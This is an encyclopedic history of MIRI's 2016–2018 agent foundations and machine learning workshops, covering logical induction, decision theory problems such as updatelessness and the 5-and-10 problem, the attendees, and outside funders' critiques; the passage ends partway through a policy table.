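# MIRI's agent foundations workshops, 2016 to 2018

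## The problems MIRI was studying and how its workshops began

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that does research in mathematics and computer science aimed at making advanced artificial intelligence safe. Between April 2016 and July 2018 it ran small workshops, most lasting two or three days, on subjects such as decision theory, uncertainty about mathematical facts, and agents that are part of the world they reason about. Many supported a programme MIRI calls agent foundations, which studies the mathematics of good reasoning and decision-making. MIRI hoped this work would make advanced AI systems understandable enough to align with human interests.

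MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. For years it mainly wrote and spoke about the dangers of AI. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy wrote in 2016 that MIRI made technical research its main work only in 2013, the year it took its present name.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) gave the reasons for the programme in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They argued that testing alone cannot justify trust in a system smarter than its designers, because such a system will find strategies that nobody thought to test. In one experiment they cited, a genetic algorithm given the task of making an oscillator turned the tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. They argued that designers therefore also need to know precisely what problem the system is meant to solve, and why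 it can be expected to solve it. They thought theorists could start specifying the problem at once, although explaining why a system would solve it had to wait until practical systems existed.

Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory of general intelligence similar to the one Claude Shannon gave for chess. In 1950 Shannon described ideal play as a search through the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can search that tree, but it is hard to justify confidence in any practical shortcut without the idea of it. Soares and Fallenstein concede that in many fields application came before theory, but they argue that some of the theory has to come first where mistakes can be fatal.

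### Three problems

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about something that computation or proof could settle. For example, someone with the full blueprint of a Rube Goldberg machine may still not know which of two chutes a ball will come out of, because tracing the mechanism takes too long. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for this kind of uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) shows why, using the claim φ that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, then "1+1=2" implies φ. Probability theory requires that P(A) ≤ P(B) whenever A implies B, so a perfect reasoner must be at least as sure of φ as of 1+1=2. Real reasoners have to hold some intermediate degree of belief in φ until they have done the calculation.

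In decision theory, an agent works out what would happen after each available action and picks the best. But a deterministic program will take exactly one action, so it is unclear what it means to ask what would happen if it took another. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the problem with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When a program plays against an exact copy of itself, standard causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed and recommends defection, although the copy is bound to make the same move. A better method would use the logical counterfactual, meaning what would follow if this algorithm gave an output that it does not in fact give. Nobody had a satisfactory way to compute one. It was also unclear what should count as a copy, since the opponent might run the same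 algorithm in another programming language, or match the program's choices only 98% of the time.

Vingean reflection, named after the writer Vernor Vinge, concerns how an agent can trust a successor more capable than itself. Engineers can verify that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement, but they can't verify an artificial general running a whole war in the same way, because the general will devise strategies that nobody foresaw. Similarly, an AI system that builds a smarter successor can't check in advance everything the successor will do, because a successor it could check that fully would not be smarter. The system could instead try to argue that the successor reasons as it does, and that its own reasoning is sound. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem blocks this argument for agents that rely on formal proof, since no consistent system of sufficient strength can prove its own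 consistency. MIRI calls this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. It uses the term "tiling" for the wider problem of building agents that approve successors like themselves.

### Logical induction

MIRI's best-known result addresses logical uncertainty. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a stock market with a share for every mathematical sentence. A share is worth $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 50%. A slow process of deduction keeps proving new theorems. Traders are programs that read the price history and place orders each day. If the prices are systematically unreasonable, a trader can profit from them.

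If the market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever, a trader who buys one share a day risks 50 cents a day until the proof appears, then gains 50 cents every day from then on. Garrabrant and colleagues say that such a trader exploits the market. Their definition values a trader's holdings each day under every assignment of true and false to sentences that fits the theorems published so far. The trader exploits the market if these values, over all days, have a floor but no ceiling. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit. A trader is efficient if its daily computation grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of the day.

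This one condition implies a surprising amount about prices. Assume that no quick method predicts the late digits of π. If the market kept charging 20 cents for "the *n*th digit is a 7", a trader could sell that share for ever larger *n* and make about 10 cents each time on average. Prices therefore have to settle near 10 cents. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives the same intuition with a bookmaker in place of the trader. The condition also constrains the prices of logically related sentences. Suppose that neither φ nor ψ has a proof but "φ or ψ" does, and that φ costs 20 cents and ψ costs 30. A trader could then buy ten shares of each for $5, and together they must be worth at least $10.

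Self-reference would break the construction without a restriction on traders. Suppose a sentence says that it is true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. Traders should buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices, so a trader who switches from buying to selling must do neither at some price in between. Their algorithm combines the efficient traders into one "supertrader", adding more of them each day, and sets prices at which the supertrader has no trade worth making.

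Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing resources, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes. It also isn't a method for making decisions, and attempts to build one on it ran into other obstacles.

### The workshops of 2012 to 2015

MIRI had been running workshops for almost four years when *Logical Induction* appeared in September 2016. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists seven in a numbered series on "Logic, Probability, and Reflection" between November 2012 and May 2014, all but one in Berkeley. Each lasted a week or more, which was long by later standards. Four people spent eight days at the first and found what MIRI calls a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently strong formal language cannot define its own truth.

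The second workshop ran for three weeks in April 2013 and led to the paper *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. In the paper, the players are programs that read each other's source code and act on what they can prove about each other. Some of them cooperate in a single round without being exploitable. The main result of the third workshop, that July, was negative. A probability distribution can learn general laws by induction, becoming certain of every true statement of the form "all numbers have this checkable property", and still give a limiting probability of zero to true statements one step more complex.

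Results were slow to reach the public. *Results from MIRI's December workshop* reports that participants at the sixth workshop, in December 2013, therefore set aside time to write while the ideas were fresh and produced seven short write-ups.

In 2015 MIRI changed the format of its workshops, holding six three-day introductory ones between May and August. Three were on decision theory, two on logical uncertainty and one on Vingean reflection. Each had nine to eleven participants, always including the MIRI researchers Fallenstein, Patrick LaVictoire, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The aim was to introduce newcomers to open problems and start collaborations. MIRI credits each workshop with starting projects that led to forum posts, such as "Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited" from the last one.

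Scott Garrabrant, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, attended the first introductory workshop, in May 2015. No workshop produced the central idea of logical induction, according to the dates in his *History of the Development of Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, 2018).

Garrabrant had worked on the subject since 2013, at first with Abram Demski, whom he met at a local discussion group. Their research group tried to pass what Garrabrant named the Benford test. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains the test with the number 3 raised to the power *f*(*n*), where *f*(*n*) grows too fast to compute quickly. A good reasoner should give a probability of about 30% that the first digit is a 1, in line with Benford's law. Garrabrant found an ugly algorithm that passed in March 2015, two months before that first workshop. He credits the workshop with his habit of writing posts for MIRI's public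 forum, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. The schedule reserved time for writing them, and he made such posts a major part of how he motivated himself.

By the time of the MIRI summer fellows programme in July 2015, Garrabrant had one algorithm that learned statistical patterns and another whose beliefs became logically consistent in the limit. He wanted a single algorithm that did both. At the programme he defined "inductive coherence", a stronger form of consistency, as a step towards this. He found the solution in February 2016, while walking to work, when he noticed that both properties follow if no gambler with finite starting wealth can win without limit by betting against the algorithm's probabilities. Jessica Taylor, a colleague at MIRI, suggested the continuity condition, and the two of them proved the core of the result the same day.

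Cleaning up the theory took the next six months. The paper's five authors all attended the eighth workshop in the numbered series in August 2016, but MIRI describes that workshop as focused on decision theory and logical counterfactuals, and Garrabrant does not mention it.

### Outside criticism and MIRI's replies

MIRI called the core of the programme "highly reliable agent designs". *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) counts it among the most controversial approaches to AI safety. Open Philanthropy carried out the most thorough outside examination of the research. In 2016 it recommended a $500,000 grant to MIRI despite "strong reservations" about the research, and turned down a larger option of $1.5 million a year for two years.

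Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI for its best recent work and received four papers and one unpublished result. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) and eight outside academics reviewed the papers. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours on the agenda as a whole. Christiano, Steinhardt and Dewey had attended the three-week workshop of April 2013, so they already knew something of the work.

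The reviewers generally found the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It made an exception for a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on reflection in a theorem prover, which a reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. The advisers agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. AI has since advanced mainly through deep learning, so that objection is stronger now than it was in 2016.

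Open Philanthropy funded MIRI anyway because it was unsure of its own judgement, since few people were qualified to assess the work. It also wanted more people and more varied approaches in the field, and it credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem early.

MIRI (2016) conceded that the reviews were generally negative, but replied that two of the criticised papers had led directly to logical induction, the unpublished result that none of the outside academics had assessed because MIRI had asked for confidentiality. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, Soares (2016) responded to the objections and accepted many of them. He agreed that neither paper was compelling on its own. One paper's method respected logical relations between claims and the other's learned statistical patterns, and he thought the interesting part was that the simple methods for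 doing each did not fit together.

Other disagreements were more fundamental. One reviewer wanted to know whether a fixed system behaves reasonably, rather than what happens in the limit, and cited a recent fix for overconfidence in a popular learning algorithm as the kind of research MIRI should do. Soares answered that the machine learning community would do that work anyway. He thought the real dispute was over how hard alignment is without a principled understanding of a system's reasoning, and whether basic research can change what kind of AI is developed first. Reviews of individual papers could hardly settle either question. MIRI had correctly predicted that the reviewers would be unimpressed, but it expected this whether or not it had made substantial progress, so their reaction is little evidence of whether it had.

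In his own assessment the following year, *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, Dewey (2017) agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory, but doubted that better ones would help. He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone to design or repair a real AI system, and few AI researchers had taken up the programme. He put the chance that the work, once mature, would significantly help researchers build aligned AI at about 20% if little other alignment research took place, and at about 10% given the alternatives. He favoured training systems to reason in ways that humans demonstrate or approve, an approach he took largely from Christiano. Even so, he thought highly reliable agent design was neglected enough to deserve support at roughly MIRI's existing size.

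Soares replied in the comments that MIRI expected a better understanding of topics such as counterfactual reasoning to help with many kinds of failure, rather than each problem corresponding to one particular disaster. He compared the danger to an early decision about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security holes decades later. He cited Shannon, Turing and Bayes as examples of useful basic theory. Their work shows that basic theory has sometimes helped in this way, but it doesn't show that MIRI's theory would.

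Another commenter worried that Christiano's approach looked better only because fewer people had looked for flaws in it. Christiano answered that his proposals were concrete enough to criticise, and that many of their problems would eventually appear in MIRI's approach too.

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to MIRI of $3,750,000 over three years, according to Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Open Philanthropy attributed the increase largely to a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation. It added that it had previously found nobody of that standing who was comparably excited about MIRI's technical research. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) quotes both statements.

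## Which workshops ran and who attended

Between April 2016 and July 2018, MIRI held ten small research workshops in Berkeley, along with a three-week colloquium that had its own workshops. Four were about machine learning, and the other six were wholly or partly about agent foundations. MIRI lists everyone who attended those six.

| Dates | Workshop | Stated topic or aim | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
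| 1–3 April 2016 | Self-Reference, Type Theory, and Formal Verification | Self-reference in type theory and theorem provers, as a way to study systems that model themselves | 8: Miëtek Bak, Benya Fallenstein, Jack Gallagher, Jason Gross, Ramana Kumar, Patrick LaVictoire, Daniel Selsam, Nathaniel Thomas |
| 12–14 August 2016 | 8th Workshop on Logic, Probability, and Reflection | Decision theory and the formal construction of logical counterfactuals | 9: Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Sam Eisenstat, Benya Fallenstein, Scott Garrabrant, Patrick LaVictoire, Nate Soares, Jessica Taylor, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
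| 11–13 November 2016 | 9th Workshop on Logic, Probability, and Reflection | Various agent foundations problems, including safe exploration, predicting humans, and self-modifying decision theories | 13: Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Ryan Carey, Andrew Critch, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Benya Fallenstein, Jack Gallagher, Scott Garrabrant, Marcello Herreshoff, Patrick LaVictoire, Nisan Stiennon, Jessica Taylor, Alex Zhu |
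| 25–26 March 2017 | Workshop on Agent Foundations and AI Safety | Current AI safety agendas, mainly agent foundations, for people new to working with MIRI | 11: Alexander Appel, Michael Dennis, Sam Eisenstat, Matt Frank, Scott Garrabrant, Juan David Gil, Patrick LaVictoire, Eliana Lorch, Eli Sennesh, Harry Slatyer, Alex Zhu |
| 18–19 November 2017 | 1st Workshop on Approaches in AI Alignment | Where agent foundations and Paul Christiano's research meet | 10: Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Paul Christiano, Andrew Critch, Wei Dai, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant, Richard Mallah, Andreas Stuhlmüller, Jessica Taylor |
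| 20–22 July 2018 | 2nd Workshop on Approaches in AI Alignment | Conceptual foundations and open problems in AI safety | 13: Jordan Alexander, Alex Appel, Lawrence Chan, Daniel Demski, James Drain, Alex Gunning, Evan Hubinger, Linda Linsefors, Alex Mennen, David Simmons, Aaron Tucker, Alex Turner, Alex Zhu |

The first workshop was on type theory, a family of formal languages that underlies much proof-checking software. A proof checker that can reason about its own language is a small, concrete example of a system that models itself, so type theory is relevant to Vingean reflection. Fallenstein and Kumar both attended. One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers admired their paper on reflection in a theorem prover. MIRI also wanted to hire one or two type theorists to build tools in this area, but in its review of 2016 it expected to leave the post unfilled for at least another six months (MIRI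 2017).

The November 2016 workshop covered a wider range of topics than the narrowly focused one in August. One topic was safe exploration, or how an agent can try unfamiliar actions without doing serious harm. Another was the difference between predicting a human and predicting HCH, Christiano's term for a human who can consult copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies. Participants also worked on which decision theory an agent would end up with if it started with a different one and could modify itself.

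### Veterans, newcomers and interns

The August and November 2016 workshops continued MIRI's numbered series and were for people who already knew the problems. MIRI calls everyone at the August workshop a veteran of past workshops, and eight of the nine appear on its earlier attendee lists. The ninth, Benson-Tilsen, then at UC Berkeley, may have attended a workshop at that summer's colloquium, for which MIRI lists only institutions, not names. In November, Zhu was the only one of the thirteen attendees not on MIRI's earlier lists.

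MIRI intended its March 2017 workshop for people with technical backgrounds who had not yet worked with it extensively. Seven of the eleven participants had not appeared on its earlier participant lists. All ten people at the November 2017 workshop had attended at least one before. Dai and Stuhlmüller had attended a decision theory workshop in September 2013.

Twelve of the thirteen participants in the July 2018 workshop were research interns, seven from MIRI and five from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at UC Berkeley. The other participant, Gunning, was not affiliated with either. Only Appel, Chan and Zhu had attended one of MIRI's earlier workshops.

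Forty-two people attended the six workshops, and 31 of them came only once. LaVictoire attended the first four, and Garrabrant and Eisenstat attended the four from August 2016 to November 2017. Fallenstein, Benson-Tilsen, Critch, Taylor and Zhu each came to three. Soares and Yudkowsky, both regulars in 2015, came only in August 2016. By then Soares had moved to a role outside research.

### The machine learning workshops

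In May 2016, MIRI announced that half its team would investigate how to specify goals and guard against errors in advanced systems inspired by neural networks (MIRI, 2016). This work became MIRI's second research agenda, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" (AAMLS), which Taylor led. MIRI then ran four workshops for people with machine learning backgrounds on long-term safety problems that researchers could already model in existing systems.

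| Dates | Participants |
|---|---|
| 26–28 August 2016 | 11: Paul Christiano, Daniel Filan, Cameron Freer, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Victoria Krakovna, Janos Kramar, Patrick LaVictoire, Jelena Luketina, Richard Mallah, Jessica Taylor, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| 21–23 October 2016 | 8: Ryan Carey, Sarah Constantin, Scott Garrabrant, Marcello Herreshoff, Patrick LaVictoire, William Saunders, Jessica Taylor, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
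| 1–3 December 2016 | 10: Ryan Carey, Cameron Freer, Scott Garrabrant, Marcello Herreshoff, Patrick LaVictoire, Moshe Looks, Jeremy Nixon, Anand Srinivasan, Jessica Taylor, Eliezer Yudkowsky |
| 1–2 April 2017 | 17: Ryan Carey, Lawrence Chan, Michael Cohen, Monica Gates, Luke Grecki, Daniel Hendrycks, Jenna Kainic, Jonathan Krause, Robert Krzyzanowski, Eric Langlois, Patrick LaVictoire, Holden Lee, Long Ouyang, Ethan Perez, Anthony Rose, Anand Srinivasan, Jessica Taylor |

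Several of the topics concerned Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good guide once someone optimises for it. At the first workshop, participants looked for a formal model of the law that would lead to mild optimisation, in which a system pursues a goal without pushing it to extremes. They also discussed cost functions that penalise side effects. The second and third workshops both covered conservative concepts, which a system learns from examples and applies only to very similar cases. In December 2016 participants compared regularisation, a standard way to keep a learning algorithm from fitting its data too closely, with quantilisation, in which an agent picks at random from its better options instead of always taking the best. MIRI names no specific topics for the April 2017 workshop, which the *Artificial Intelligence Journal* helped to fund.

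Many of the same people attended both programmes. LaVictoire and Taylor attended all four machine learning workshops, bringing LaVictoire's total to eight of MIRI's ten small workshops in this period. Garrabrant attended two of the four and Yudkowsky three. The series ended in April 2017. In its review of that year, MIRI (2018) reported that AAMLS work had proved "less obviously tractable" than its other agendas and that the AAMLS researchers had moved to other projects. By November 2017 MIRI was listing Taylor as independent.

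### The 2016 colloquium

MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, hosted the Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI at MIRI's offices from 27 May to 17 June 2016. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) reports that over 50 people from 25 institutions attended, with an average of 15 present on any day of talks or workshops.

Each week had a theme and ended with a workshop. The workshops covered transparency (28–29 May), robustness and error-tolerance (4–5 June), preference specification (11–12 June), and agent models and multi-agent dilemmas (17 June). The robustness workshop had fourteen participants, and the others had twenty each. According to MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)*, the plan was for each workshop to open with a few short talks, after which participants would draw up an agenda and split into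 small groups. People could move between groups as the work changed.

The last theme, the closest to agent foundations, was agents whose actions change their environment, as when a widely used spam filter leads spammers to write different messages. In a talk that week, Critch presented a new theorem about reasoners with limited resources, which built on *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the paper from the April 2013 workshop.

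Participants also discussed logical counterfactuals. Taylor had been working on "memoryless Cartesian environments", where "Cartesian" means that a clear boundary separates the agent from the world. The group discussed how to extend the idea to agents without such a boundary. They also discussed whether an agent could learn about counterfactuals from "logically past" experience, and so explore alternatives with little chance of trying them in the real world. MIRI reported new insights into logical counterfactuals, with new formalisms, but did not say what the insights were. It also reported applications of its recent work on logical uncertainty to decision theory. The workshop on the same subject in August was about two months later, so some of the work done there was already under way.

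MIRI thought the preference specification workshop drew the most excitement. The colloquium also led Rafael Cosman and other attendees to develop safety tests for OpenAI Gym, a collection of environments for training and comparing learning agents. The tests illustrated problems such as whether an operator can interrupt an agent. Attendees told MIRI that the event needed more structure, and MIRI planned to make future events shorter and more focused, like its earlier workshops.

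### Conflicts between the sources

MIRI counted 17 talks and four weekend workshops for the colloquium in its summer recap, but 18 talks and three weekend workshops in its review of 2016. The schedule suggests how both could be right. It lists 17 talks on colloquium days and one more, by Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, during the transparency workshop. The fourth workshop took place on a Friday, so it wasn't strictly a weekend event.

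The Future of Humanity Institute's review of 2016 repeated the recap's attendance figures almost word for word, so it does not independently confirm them. The review said that an average of fifteen people were "presenting" each day, where the recap said "present". This must be a slip, because no day had more than three scheduled talks.

A more serious conflict is between two versions of MIRI's list of workshops. One leaves out the August 2016 workshop on decision theory and lists the ten participants of the November 2017 workshop, with the same affiliations, under the April 2017 machine learning workshop. The other lists the 17 people in the table above for the April workshop. Taylor is the only person on both lists of participants.

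The 17 names are very probably right, because the version with ten names has other copying errors. It lists the July 2013 participants under the April 2013 workshop and includes the type theory workshop twice. MIRI confirmed in a newsletter that it ran a machine learning workshop in early April 2017, but didn't name any participants.

The August 2016 workshop did take place. That month, MIRI (2016) reported running two workshops, one on decision theory for "long-time collaborators and staff" and one on machine learning.

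MIRI's annual totals also fit the fuller list. For 2016 it counted six workshops outside the colloquium, three on agent foundations and three on AAMLS. The list matches that count only if the type theory workshop is included under agent foundations, so MIRI must have classified it that way. For 2017 it counted three, on agent foundations, AAMLS and Christiano's research agenda. MIRI's newsletter also described the November 2017 event as a workshop on Christiano's agenda, although the fuller description gives agent foundations equal weight.

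CHAI (2018), the other organisation involved in the July 2018 workshop, published the same thirteen names. MIRI's *August 2018 Newsletter* (2018) also mentions the event.

MIRI's list leaves out some of these researchers' meetings. Ten members of MIRI flew to Oxford in May 2016 for a week-long workshop on "The Control Problem in AI". Its programme ranged from geopolitical strategy to technical methods of control, according to the Future of Humanity Institute (2016). CHAI (2018) recorded a day in April 2018 when researchers from MIRI and CHAI worked together on problems of mutual interest. The list omits both meetings, along with the "large number" of internal research retreats and other events that MIRI held in 2017.

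### Attendees whom MIRI hired

Several participants joined MIRI's staff. MIRI announced in April 2017 that Eisenstat and Herreshoff, both previously at Google, were joining that month, a few days after Eisenstat attended the workshop for newcomers. Benson-Tilsen also joined in 2017. Abram Demski had accepted a research fellowship by August 2016, before the November workshop, but had to finish a PhD before starting. Gallagher, who attended the type theory workshop, became a research intern and worked on type theory.

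These dates don't show that the workshops of 2016 and 2017 led to the jobs. Herreshoff had attended MIRI's first workshop in 2012, Demski one in July 2013 and Eisenstat one in May 2015, so MIRI had known all three for years. Hubinger was already an intern at MIRI in July 2018, and joined its research staff after a later internship at OpenAI. In *What I’ll be doing at MIRI*, Hubinger wrote that MIRI would be the easiest and most convenient place to continue doing research. MIRI did credit its 2015 summer fellows programme with identifying one full-time and two part-time researchers.

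### Documented outputs and inferred links

MIRI credits its 2015 workshops with particular forum posts, but for those of 2016 to 2018 it gives only topics or aims.

Any account of what the later workshops produced has to distinguish documented outputs from inferred links. A documented output is a result that MIRI or the result's author says came from a particular workshop. An inferred link rests only on a match in date, people and subject. A reader could easily confuse the two in MIRI's April 2017 newsletter, which announced a new forum post, "Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory", and the March workshop on agent foundations in the same short list of research updates without connecting them.

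It is easy to match a post to a workshop by author and subject, because the people who attended most often also worked on the same problems between workshops. Garrabrant was a full-time researcher at MIRI throughout, so almost any post of his on decision theory would match some workshop. Dates are of limited help, because MIRI said in early 2017 that it had a backlog of decision theory results to write up, and a post might describe work from months before or from one of the retreats that MIRI did not list.

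A lack of posts is also only weak evidence that a workshop achieved little. From early 2017 MIRI kept more of its research results private, so participants may have made progress that it never published.

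## The decision theory results of 2016 and 2017

Neither MIRI nor any author credits a decision theory result from 2016 or 2017 to the workshops of April, August and November 2016 or March 2017. Any link between a result and a workshop is therefore inferred at best, and the dates rule out a link for two of the closest matches.

### Self-reference in type theory

In a typed programming language, every piece of a program has a type, such as "whole number" or "function from whole numbers to text". In type theory, each type is also a statement, and a program of that type is a proof of it. For example, a function that turns any A into a B is a proof that A implies B. Proof checkers such as Agda work this way. Self-reference arises when someone uses the language to describe its own programs. Since programs are proofs, the language can then express claims about what can be proved in it.

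Two weeks before the April 2016 workshop, MIRI advertised for a researcher to build tools of this kind. The first missing tool listed in the advertisement, *Seeking Research Fellows in Type Theory and Machine Self-Reference* (2016), is a theorem prover that can construct proofs about software that uses a very similar theorem prover. MIRI thought existing projects either used too weak a logic or didn't let a language represent itself. It expected the work to take several years, and by 2022 it was no longer actively trying to fill the post.

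Jason Gross, Jack Gallagher and Benya Fallenstein attended the workshop and together wrote *Löb's Theorem*, a paper on the workshop's subject. The theorem is that any system that can prove "if X is provable, then X is true" for some statement X can already prove X. In type theory, a proof of "if X is provable, then X" is an interpreter, which takes the code of any program of type X and runs it to produce a result. If a language had an interpreter for every type, Löb's theorem would supply a program of every type, including the type that stands for a contradiction. A consistent language to which the theorem applies therefore cannot contain its own interpreter, which is the Löbian obstacle in programming terms.

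Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein checked three versions of Löb's theorem in Agda. The shortest adds the theorem to a tiny language as an axiom and shows in 12 lines that no contradiction follows. Another, about a hundred lines long, proves the theorem by assuming a quine, a program that outputs its own source code. The third assumes only that the language can quote its own syntax.

An anonymous draft of the paper with these proofs is dated 19 March 2016, thirteen days before the April workshop began, so the paper probably did not originate there. In *lob*, the code repository, Gross says that one part of the work began with Fallenstein's help at MIRI's June 2015 decision theory workshop. *Löb's Theorem* is a write-up of that code, so it is partly a documented output of the 2015 workshop.

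### Updatelessness and "Son of X"

The August 2016 workshop was about decision theory and logical counterfactuals. Among its participants' posts, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's "Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals" matches this topic most closely ("Garrabrant inductor" is another name for a logical inductor). Benson-Tilsen's *Index of some decision theory posts* describes it as a proposal to learn an action's consequences from the results that similar, "logically previous" agents got when they took it. The inferred link between the workshop and the post is weak, because participants in MIRI's colloquium had already discussed learning from "logically past" experience in June.

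The index also lists a slightly later post by Scott Garrabrant, "Updatelessness and Son of X". It starts from the claim that agents using most decision theories would rewrite themselves to use a different one. Newcomb's problem is an example. An agent can take only a closed box, or take both it and a second box that holds a small sum. A reliable predictor has put a large sum in the closed box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) takes both boxes, since its choice can't change what is already inside. But if the agent could rewrite itself before the prediction, it would make itself take only the closed box, because this would cause the predictor to fill it. Garrabrant calls the rewritten agent "Son of CDT", and more generally uses "Son of X" for the agent that X would rewrite itself into.

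Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, which Garrabrant considered perhaps the best proposal available, is meant to avoid this instability. An updateless agent uses its prior beliefs to choose a policy, with an action for every possible observation, and then follows it. This is hard to define when an observation is the result of a calculation. A designer can hide the result of a coin toss from an agent while it chooses its policy, but if the observation is the millionth digit of π, the agent may compute it while choosing.

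Garrabrant suggested giving the part of the agent that chooses the policy a small, fixed amount of computation. The result of any calculation too hard to do within that limit counts as an observation, and the policy specifies what to do for each possible result. Such a policy is equivalent to a single program that does the harder calculations and then acts on the results. Being updateless about logic therefore amounts to a very limited agent choosing which program to run once it has more computing power. An agent X that gains computing power over time and can rewrite itself is in the same position. Its later self runs the program its earlier self chose, so the updateless version of X and Son of X are the same agent.

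Garrabrant did not regard this as a solution. Predicting Son of X requires working out what X would turn into and then reasoning about the new agent, which is probably harder to understand than X. The argument also leaves open which decision procedure the limited agent should use. A commenter who had proposed much the same idea in 2011 asked how much computation that agent should get. With too little, its estimates might be so noisy that it makes terrible decisions, but with too much, it learns facts that weaken its position when bargaining with other agents. Rival AI builders might then race to have their systems commit as early as possible.

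The post can't have come out of the November 2016 workshop, because GreaterWrong (2016), a mirror of the LessWrong forum, dates it to 4 November, a week earlier. But the workshop covered the same subject, decision theories that result from other decision theories modifying themselves, and Garrabrant may well have brought the question to it.

Garrabrant returned to the subject in October 2017 with *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem*. In the simple models where updatelessness works, the agent knows all of logic from the start, so its later selves can follow its policy without thinking. An agent that learns mathematics as it goes has to hand control to a later self that it doesn't understand. Garrabrant compared this to a human trying to direct a more powerful AI, which makes the problem closely related to Vingean reflection.

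### Two obstacles for agents that use logical inductors

A natural way to build on logical induction is for an agent to use a logical inductor's prices as its probabilities. Garrabrant (2017) showed in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* that this leads to two failures.

Suppose an agent can take either 5 or 10, and its utility is a tenth of the amount, so 0.5 or 1. It takes 5 if the inductor's prices give 5 the higher expected utility, and otherwise takes 10. Ideally it would learn to take 10, but a rich trader can prevent this with conditional bets, which the market cancels if their condition turns out false. The trader starts with most of the money in the market and uses it to hold the expected utility of taking 5 at about 0.5 and that of taking 10 at about 0. The agent then takes 5. The trader's bets about 5 were accurate, and the market cancels the bets about 10,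 so the trader loses nothing and can do the same again the next day. The false price persists because the agent never takes 10, which would show that the price was wrong.

One remedy is to force the agent to explore. Garrabrant's modified agent takes any action that the market gives a probability below some small number ε. It then discovers that 10 pays more, and it takes 5 at most a fraction ε of the time. But an agent that makes many decisions this way will sometimes take a disastrous action on purpose. The agent can also learn the wrong lesson from exploring, because other agents may find an exploratory action harder to predict than a deliberate one.

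To show this, Garrabrant changed the utility to (A + 100·P(A=5))/1000, where A is the amount taken and P(A=5) is the market's probability that the agent takes 5. An agent that reliably takes 5, and is predicted to, gets about 0.105. But the market doesn't predict when the agent will explore, so at those times P(A=5) is the same whichever amount the agent takes, and taking 10 yields 0.005 more than taking 5 would have. The agent therefore learns to take 10, the market learns to predict this, and the agent's utility falls to about 0.010. For the same reason, such an agent learns to defect in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it.

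In the comments, Vladimir Slepnev (who posts as cousin_it) pointed out that agents with access to a halting oracle, or working in modal logic, don't need forced exploration. He concluded that this obstacle comes from the approximation rather than the ideal being approximated. Sam Eisenstat agreed that ideas from provability solve the 5-and-10 problem if the inductor respects the basic rules of logic and gives probability 1 to whatever has a proof. But the research was aimed at cases where the agent lacks the computing power to prove what its actions lead to and must generalise from experience. Eisenstat thought those cases would need new ideas.

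The other obstacle concerns updatelessness. A random bit *b* is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The agent knows the bit. The predictor does not, though it is otherwise much more powerful and can work out what the agent would do given either value. The agent's utility is (A + 100·*b*·Q)/1000, where Q is the predictor's probability that the agent would take 5 if the bit were 0. If the predictions are accurate, the four possible policies give the following results.

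| Policy | Utility if *b* = 0 | Utility if *b* = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Always take 5 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.055 |
| Take 10 if *b* = 0, 5 if *b* = 1 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.0075 |
| Take 5 if *b* = 0, 10 if *b* = 1 | 0.005 | 0.110 | 0.0575 |

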